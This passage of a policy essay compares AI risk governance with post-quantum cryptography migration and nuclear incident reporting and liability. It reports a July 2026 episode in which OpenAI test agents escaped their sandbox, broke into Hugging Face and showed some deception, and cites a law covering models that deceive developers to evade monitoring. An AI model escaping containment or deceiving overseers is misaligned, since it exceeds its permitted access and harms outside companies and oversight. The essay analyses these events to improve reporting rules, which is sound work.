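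DigiCert, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, is also aiming for 2029. *DigiCert's 2029 post-quantum infrastructure migration plan* (Kelly, 2026) explains that the company wants time to fix problems before the 2030 deadlines set by NIST and EU governments. PQShield's *On Quantum Timelines* points out that the companies' date is a target for finishing the work, not a forecast of when a quantum computer that can break current encryption will arrive.

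The American order gives power companies, hospitals and banks help with planning but no deadline. It also tells agencies to "transition" without defining the word. A server that supports the new method but still accepts the old one is open to a downgrade attack, in which someone interferes with the connection to make both sides fall back on the old method. In 2014 attackers could exploit an outdated web encryption protocol this way because many servers still allowed it. Goldberg and Voci want agencies to count the transition as complete only when they have switched off the old methods. That is the right test, but public websites can't meet it soon because many visitors will have old browsers.

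The move to post-quantum key agreement is well advanced on the web. InfoQ (2025) reported that about 29% of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption at the start of 2025 and about half did by that December. By mid-2026, over two-thirds of browser traffic used it. When bots are included, the share was 57.3% of requests from July to September 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*. The change was fairly easy because a few browser makers and network companies could turn the new method on for everyone.

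These figures cover only connections that pass through Cloudflare, and they don't measure the switch to post-quantum signatures, which has barely begun. An ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, so it can slow connections down. Browsers, websites and certificate issuers also have to change together. Cloudflare reached its first signature milestone in summer 2026, when it began supporting post-quantum authentication between its own network and its customers' servers (*Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported*). Many routers, email servers and identity systems don't yet support any post-quantum methods.

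### How much smaller the machine has become

Gidney's estimate of the number of physical qubits needed to break 2,048-bit RSA fell between 2019 and 2025, about equally because the attack needs fewer logical qubits (1,399, down from about 6,190) and because each logical qubit needs fewer physical qubits (640, down from roughly 3,200). However, the newer attack would take most of a week instead of eight hours.

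| Date | Encryption | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | Elliptic-curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| October 2026 | RSA | Superconducting "cat" | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| October 2026 | Elliptic-curve | Superconducting "cat" | Up to 30,000 | 1 hour |

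The last two rows come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Cat qubits rarely suffer one of the two kinds of quantum error, so they need fewer spare qubits for correction. An attacker with 611,000 of them could break RSA in 1.25 hours, which is 60 times faster but takes 27 times as many qubits. Estimates for other designs are similarly low. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists one that needs fewer than 100,000 qubits to break RSA. In March 2026, the company Oratomic estimated that about 10,000 neutral atoms would be enough to break elliptic-curve encryption. A machine can move these atoms around to connect any of them.

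These estimates assume different hardware, so the drop from 20 million to 22,593 qubits doesn't measure how much closer the threat is. A design that needs few qubits is no closer to working if engineers can't yet build its type of qubit in large numbers. But advances in hardware, error correction and algorithms multiply each other's effects, which makes sudden jumps in progress likely. Cloudflare argues that dismissing the threat would require believing that every competing type of quantum computer will stall.

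Public estimates may also become less useful as a warning. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, predicted at the end of 2025 that people would eventually stop publishing such estimates to avoid helping attackers. Cloudflare thinks this has now happened, since both Google and Oratomic held back details. Outsiders quickly reproduced Google's circuits, which suggests they can still follow progress on the algorithms, but a secret effort to build the hardware would be harder to follow.

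### How an AI model helped to eliminate HAWK

HAWK was a lattice candidate in NIST's contest for additional signature schemes. It passed two rounds of review over two years, and in May 2026 NIST advanced it and eight other candidates to the third round. Anthropic published an attack on it two months later.

HAWK's security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. The mathematicians Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry would reduce the problem to one in a lattice of about half the dimension. They didn't know of a usable symmetry in HAWK, but Claude Mythos Preview found one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding and checking the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of computing. The researcher in charge was not a lattice specialist and mostly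 gave advice on managing the project. One AI agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work.

| Version | Estimated cost of finding a key, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The figures for the two full versions come from *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026). An ordinary server with 96 processor cores can recover a HAWK-256 key in under four hours. Nobody can carry out the 2¹⁰⁸ operations needed to break HAWK-512, but it still failed NIST's lowest security grade, which requires an attack to take as much computation as finding an AES-128 key, or about 2¹⁴³ operations. Doubling the size of HAWK's parameters would have restored the margin but made the scheme uncompetitive. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew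 HAWK on 29 July, the day after publication, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The competition worked as it should, since HAWK protected no real systems and its designers had published everything an attacker needed. But the attack also shows that a few years of review guarantee little about a scheme's security. SIKE, an earlier candidate for key agreement, had lasted about five years when researchers broke it in 2022 with an hour of computing on a laptop. Neither attack needed a quantum computer. The HAWK attack doesn't work on NIST's published standards, but AI has made it much easier to search for one that does.

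Most post-quantum web connections are hybrids, which combine a key from ML-KEM with one from an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real traffic in 2019, they also paired it with an older method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed anyone. But if the post-quantum half of a hybrid fails, the hybrid gives no protection against a quantum computer.

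Organisations therefore also need to be able to change algorithms quickly, which engineers call crypto-agility. In a well-designed system, they can do this by changing a setting instead of rebuilding the software or replacing the device. The American order doesn't mention agility, and Goldberg and Voci want the guidance for agencies to add it. But they don't want every system to support every algorithm, because extra code contains more flaws and gives attackers more chances to force a system to use a weaker algorithm.

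### Preparing for AI before the attack

The same approach could work for software that AI models might attack. Anthropic reports that language models already find flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Similarly, in cryptography research, Mythos Preview took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the result.

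Mosca's rule helps here too. If a flaw is dangerous only until it is repaired, X is zero, and we compare the time needed for repairs with the time until attackers have a capable enough model. At the sixfold yearly improvement estimated earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power catches up after about 15 months. A hospital that needs two years to replace the software in its scanners would then be exposed for nine months. Developers can shorten this exposure by giving defenders a new model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, but only if the defenders use the time for repairs.

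*Mythos-Class Frontier Models and PQC Migration* (2026) points out that AI systems able to find unknown flaws have arrived during the move to post-quantum encryption. Mythos Preview found mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption. These were programmers' mistakes, not weaknesses in the mathematics. Newly written post-quantum code will contain such mistakes too, which supports Mosca's warning about rushing.

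Governments can also prepare for a pandemic without knowing whether it will come from nature, a laboratory accident or someone using AI to design a pathogen. Better ventilation and air filters, stocks of good masks, and monitoring of sewage for unfamiliar microbes help in all three cases. But vaccine designers need to see the pathogen first. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccine was approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and many governments now aim for 100 days. Cryptographers had an easier task because they could study Shor's algorithm decades before anyone could run it.

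| Threat | Known method? | Measurable distance? | Candidate remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum code-breaking | Yes, since 1994 | Roughly, from qubit numbers and error rates | Yes, and many systems already use it |
| Hacking with AI | In general, but not the particular flaws | Partly, by testing models | Repairs, one flaw at a time |
| A pandemic that AI helps to cause | In outline, but not the pathogen | Poorly | General measures, then a vaccine |
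| Loss of control of an AI system | No | Poorly | None that specialists agree on |

Preparing early therefore works best against hacking and fairly well against pandemics. It works badly against loss of control of AI, which has no agreed fix comparable to replacement encryption. A developer can strengthen monitoring and security in advance, but can't show that these would stop a system whose abilities and methods nobody has yet seen.

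Governments were slow to act even though the method of attack was known. NIST asked for replacements 22 years after Peter Shor published his algorithm, and the American deadline for replacing digital signatures comes 37 years after publication. Governments that wait for an equally precise description of an AI threat will probably act too late, since the most capable models change within months.

### Whether quantum technology needs its own rules

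Most of this work has needed no special law for quantum computers. Standards bodies changed the encryption, and governments used their purchasing power. The main rules on quantum computers are export controls, although Kop also wants an international agency. Governments are also trying to speed up the technology's development. According to the law firm Skadden (2026), Trump signed an order to promote quantum innovation on the same day as the encryption order.

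In *The UN Has Passed a Resolution to Make AI Safer*, Krause (2024), a researcher in international security, argues that quantum technology urgently needs its own model of governance. Krause thinks governments regulated AI too late, after companies had built and sold their systems, and that regulating quantum computers will be even harder once they matter to national security. Krause proposes that the UN General Assembly extend its 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI to quantum computing and communication, which would be quick but not legally binding.

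Huizing Lemstra and Propp take a different view in *Foundations for a Lens of Quantum Governance* (October 2026). They argue that the problems are familiar, such as who gets access to scarce machines and who is responsible when something goes wrong, and that quantum technology does not in itself show existing frameworks to be inadequate. They want regulators to examine how each application affects them.

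Quantum key distribution supports their argument. It sends a key as particles of light, which an eavesdropper can't read without disturbing them. But this doesn't solve the problem of whom to trust. The method doesn't prove who is at the other end, and over long distances the key has to pass through relay stations whose operators everyone must trust. Several national security agencies consider it suitable only for niche uses and recommend post-quantum cryptography instead.

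Blind quantum computing, another of the paper's examples, may need more attention from regulators. It would let a customer run a program on someone else's quantum computer without revealing the program or the data. This would keep a drug company's research private, but it would also prevent the machine's owner from seeing whether a customer was breaking encryption. AI companies can watch accounts for signs of misuse, whereas the owner of such a machine would have to rely on checking customers before giving them access.

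## Reporting accidents and paying for the damage

Cryptographers could prepare for quantum computers because they already knew how the attack would work, but reactor operators often discover a weakness only when something goes wrong, so they need to hear about failures at other plants. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and staff misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much worse at full power. The company didn't pass the warning on to its other customers, and eighteen months later the same sequence of events melted half the core at Three Mile Island.

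### What an American plant must report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets different deadlines for different events.

| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency |
| 4 hours | The reactor shuts down automatically when nobody planned it |
| 8 hours | Staff find a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working |
| 60 days | A written report on the causes, the consequences and the repairs |

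The eight-hour rule covers near misses. If staff discover that both backup pumps would have failed, they must report it even if nobody needed the pumps. The rules list what triggers a report, so staff don't have to judge how much the discovery matters. The commission publishes most of the reports. These deadlines are long-standing, but some may change because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months.

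The commission's analysts then estimate the chance that each of the more serious events would have led to core damage, given what had already failed. They call an event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, which held, to contain the pressure. The analysts estimated a chance of about 6 in 1,000 that the plant's faults that year would have led to core damage. Near misses like this give engineers some data on accidents that are too rare to study by counting them.

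Governments rate nuclear and radiological events for the public on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7. A near miss can reach level 3 because the scale also counts lost layers of protection. The scale is much less useful while an accident is happening. Japanese officials first rated Fukushima at 4, then 5, and raised the rating to 7 only after a month.

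### The industry's own inspectors

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear company in the United States because the public and the regulator blamed the whole industry. Later that year, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at each plant, observing and interviewing workers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It also collects reports of faults and warns its other members about them.

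INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied it in the early 1990s, called the companies "hostages of each other", because an accident at a badly run plant could close even well-run ones. INPO keeps its grades from the public, but chief executives hear them at a yearly meeting in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

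When all that fails, the regulator can step in. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president told the board of the company that ran the plant that senior management was at fault, and the company's chairman and president left within months.

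American reactors have run much better since INPO began. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every American operator joined and there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same years, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that output rose by about 10% at reactors whose owners had to compete in open electricity markets. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors prevented the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

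Secrecy probably makes companies more open with INPO, but it also keeps the public from judging them. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group, reasoning that companies had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release them.

### Laboratories report much less

In the United States, a laboratory's duty to report an accident depends on what it studies and who funds it. A laboratory that holds select agents must tell the government immediately about a theft, loss or release, and follow up in writing within seven days. The government receives roughly 200 reports of releases a year, most of them minor. Institutions that receive NIH funding must report significant accidents with recombinant DNA within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. A private laboratory covered by neither set of rules may have to report only to the workplace safety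 agency, and only if a worker is badly hurt.

Even the strictest of these rules depends on laboratories being honest. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with the bacterium that causes it, a select agent. The university reported the infection only in 2007, after a campaign group had asked for its records. The government suspended the university's select agent research, and the university later paid $1 million. No body like INPO inspects all laboratories and compares them, so a laboratory that reports many accidents may just be more honest than others.

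### Proposals for AI

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) looks for lessons in nine American fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes any reporting system by seven design choices. The table applies these to the two nuclear systems.

| Design choice | Reports to the NRC | Reports to INPO |
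|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mostly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Operator to regulator | Companies to their own institute |
| Type of incident | Safety, with separate rules for security | Safety |
| How far the event went | From a dangerous fault to actual harm | The same, and smaller problems |
| Enforcement | Legal duty | Condition of membership |
| Anonymity of the reporter | None | Confidential |
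| What happens next | Publication, inspection, possible fines | Warnings to other members |

Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer their mistakes. They suggest a separate system for each goal, as the nuclear industry in effect has.

They also want reports from several kinds of people. One study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation regulator. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. With AI, the developer, the company hosting the model and the victim may each see a different part of an incident.

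The Frontier Model Forum is an early AI counterpart to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, but the forum doesn't inspect or grade them. When INPO was founded in 1979, most electricity companies had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other. AI companies compete for the same customers. Their shared reputation might be enough reason to start cooperating, but no insurer yet bases their premiums on a common grade.

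In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a compulsory system for reporting AI incidents, based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dual-use biology. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a safety case covering extreme dangers such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, including a near miss. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws. If a non-expert then did so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it even if no attack followed.

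The developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model to find the cause, and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. That last power was missing after the Davis-Besse warning in 1977.

Under Ortega's definition, nobody has to list every possible AI accident in advance. But the developer writes the claims, so a developer that claimed less would have less to report. For the system to work, the agency would have to reject vague cases before release. Ortega also covers only models that a company has released to the public.

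### What the law requires in late 2026

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals the model weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
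- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the last of these can be a near miss. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, this law would require the developer to report it only if someone was hurt.

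New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. Its reporting deadline runs from when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has happened (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). Illinois has passed a law that also requires yearly independent audits of large developers. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm.

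| Rule | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
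| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU rules are broader than California's because they cover a serious breach even if nobody is injured. They still leave out most events that someone stops in time, whereas an American reactor operator would have to report such events.

California's system also does little to help other companies learn from accidents. Developers and members of the public file confidential reports through a portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to CalMatters (2025), the state can share these reports with the governor and legislators, but the public can't get them through records requests, and companies may ask for trade secrets to be removed. The office will publish its first summary of the reports in 2027.

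### The escape of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams noticed agents breaking their restrictions in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, dealt with part of the problem and resumed testing. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

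Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI linked the attack to itself on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. That was about eight weeks after the first warning signs and 24 days after the June alert. In its full technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

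The table shows when a first report would have been due if each rule had applied to the event, counting both from the June alert and from the day OpenAI made the connection.

| Deadline | Counted from 27 June | Counted from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (NRC, for a reactor) | 27 or 28 June | 20 or 21 July |
| 24 hours (Ortega) | 28 June | 21 July |
| 72 hours (New York) | 30 June | 23 July |
| 5 days (EU Code) | 2 July | 25 July |
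| 15 days (California) | 12 July | 4 August |

If the deadline ran from 20 July, none of these rules would have been more than a day faster than what OpenAI did voluntarily. If it ran from the June alert, every rule except California's would have got a report to a government at least nine days before the break-in. Which events trigger the duty to report therefore matters much more than the length of the deadline.

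Probably none of the AI rules would have led to an early report. A California official told legislators in August that the escape "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to the exclusion for tests. But the law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Outside investigators found some deception by the agents, so a stricter reading of the fourth category might have covered the event. OpenAI could reply that the event didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

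New York's law wasn't yet in force. The EU rules and Ortega's proposal are aimed at models that a company releases, but the model mainly responsible was for internal research. They might still have applied to the event because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, played a smaller part.

The June alert also shows that a deadline doesn't help when staff don't think an event is serious, because they won't report it under a law that covers only serious events. Nuclear rules avoid this problem by using simple triggers, and an AI law could do the same by making every unauthorised connection from a test environment reportable. This needn't overwhelm a regulator. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, and an agency could read dozens of reports. It would also need the power to stop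 a test and staff who understood the reports. Without those, a report filed on 28 June might have gone unread while the agents carried on.

A central office might also have helped by comparing reports from both companies. OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether it had been affected, but the two companies didn't realise until 20 July that they were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The volunteer-run AI Incident Database couldn't do this because it relies on news reports, so it records incidents only after they become public.

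OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the models had behaved. But it limited them to 18 days of activity, starting on 26 June, and they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff missed the signs in May. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission with the power to compel testimony put much of the blame on the plant's management and training and on the regulator.

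OpenAI reported another escape on 25 September, five days after it happened. That was much faster, but the disclosure was still voluntary and the company was under close scrutiny.

The July escape has shifted the politics toward stricter rules. OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened, although it opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that increased the risk of critical harm, including a serious failure of controls. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the escape.

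In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November his office announced next steps towards mandatory standards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review of SB 53 published that month, still lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the state's unfinished tasks.

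### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Reporting an accident may prevent another, but it doesn't compensate the victims. In the 1950s American companies wouldn't build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has extended several times, most recently until the end of 2065.

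After a severe accident, the operator must pay for harm to the public regardless of fault, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. Its cover also pays for claims against suppliers, which saves victims from having to work out whether a faulty pump or a tired operator caused the release. Each large plant must buy $500 million of insurance. If that runs out, every company in the industry contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the total is:

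$500 million + (95 × $166 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Liability stops there, and although Congress has promised to consider further compensation, the law doesn't guarantee any. The companies pay their contributions in yearly instalments of about $25 million per reactor, so the pool would take more than six years to fill.

The American system has had only one large test, the Three Mile Island accident. Insurers paid about $71 million in compensation and legal costs, well within their cover. Japan sets no cap on an operator's liability, and compensation for Fukushima has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the American limit. The operator couldn't pay that, so the government lent it the money and took control of the company.

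### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because companies don't have to insure against the worst accidents. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the cap would leave about $84 billion uncovered. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the cap is worth about $840,000 per reactor per year, and if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million. Published estimates also vary widely. The Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year in 2008, while two economists had estimated $22 million in 1990.

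Defenders of liability caps rightly point out that unlimited liability is limited in practice, because a company can't pay more than it owns, as Fukushima showed. But a cap also protects companies that could pay more than it requires. Under the American pool, the operator that caused the accident contributes no more per reactor than careful operators do. The main financial reason for an operator in the pool to avoid an accident is that it would lose a plant worth billions.

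An AI developer wouldn't lose its model in the same way. It could fix the problem and sell access again within days, so more of its incentive to be careful has to come from legal liability.

### Copying the nuclear system for AI

Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that frontier AI developers should be liable, up to a limit and regardless of fault, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. They would have to insure against this liability. Trout hopes that insurers would then inspect developers and charge careless ones more, as the nuclear industry's insurers do.

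Insurers have so far been reluctant to cover AI. Since January 2026, standard American policy wording has let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business insurance. Insurers were similarly reluctant to cover nuclear reactors in 1957. A cap on liability might persuade them to cover AI, because they could then calculate the most they would have to pay. But Congress capped nuclear liability largely to get companies to build reactors at all. AI companies are already investing heavily without a cap, so the public would gain less by granting one.

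A better version would require a fixed amount of insurance and leave liability above that amount unlimited, as several countries do for nuclear power. Developers could also share a pool, though it would have few members. Six developers would each have to promise about $2.7 billion to match the American nuclear pool. The largest developers could afford that, and each member would have a strong reason to watch the others.

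The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests making developers pay for near misses instead. Suppose that for every thousand accidents costing $10 million, there is one that costs $100 billion, which no company could pay. That unpaid damage averages $100 million per smaller accident, so a court would add $100 million to the $10 million each time. The July escape is the kind of case Weil has in mind, because it did modest damage but was a serious warning. But a court would have to estimate how often such an accident turns into a catastrophe, and nobody has the data to do that.

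All these schemes depend on identifying the developer responsible. This is easy with a reactor, although it is harder to trace an individual illness to one. About 2,000 people sued over Three Mile Island, and in 1996 a federal judge dismissed their claims for lack of evidence that they had received enough radiation to make them ill. The July escape was also easy to trace, because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI had the logs.

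A criminal who used AI to plan an attack would leave much weaker evidence. They might use one company's chatbot for advice, and a second company's model, downloaded and altered, to write the code. Investigators might never learn which models were involved or whether an ordinary search engine would have done as well. Making the original developer pay regardless would spare victims from having to argue over these questions, but it could stop any company within reach of the courts from publishing model weights. Businesses that use the models would also have less reason to be careful, unless the developer could recover some of the money from them.

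When nobody can identify the developer, a common fund could still pay the victims. The United States has such a fund for oil spills, financed mainly by a tax on each barrel. It can pay for the clean-up when nobody knows whose oil it is. An AI fund could charge developers by revenue or computing power, but a careful developer would then pay as much as a careless one of the same size.
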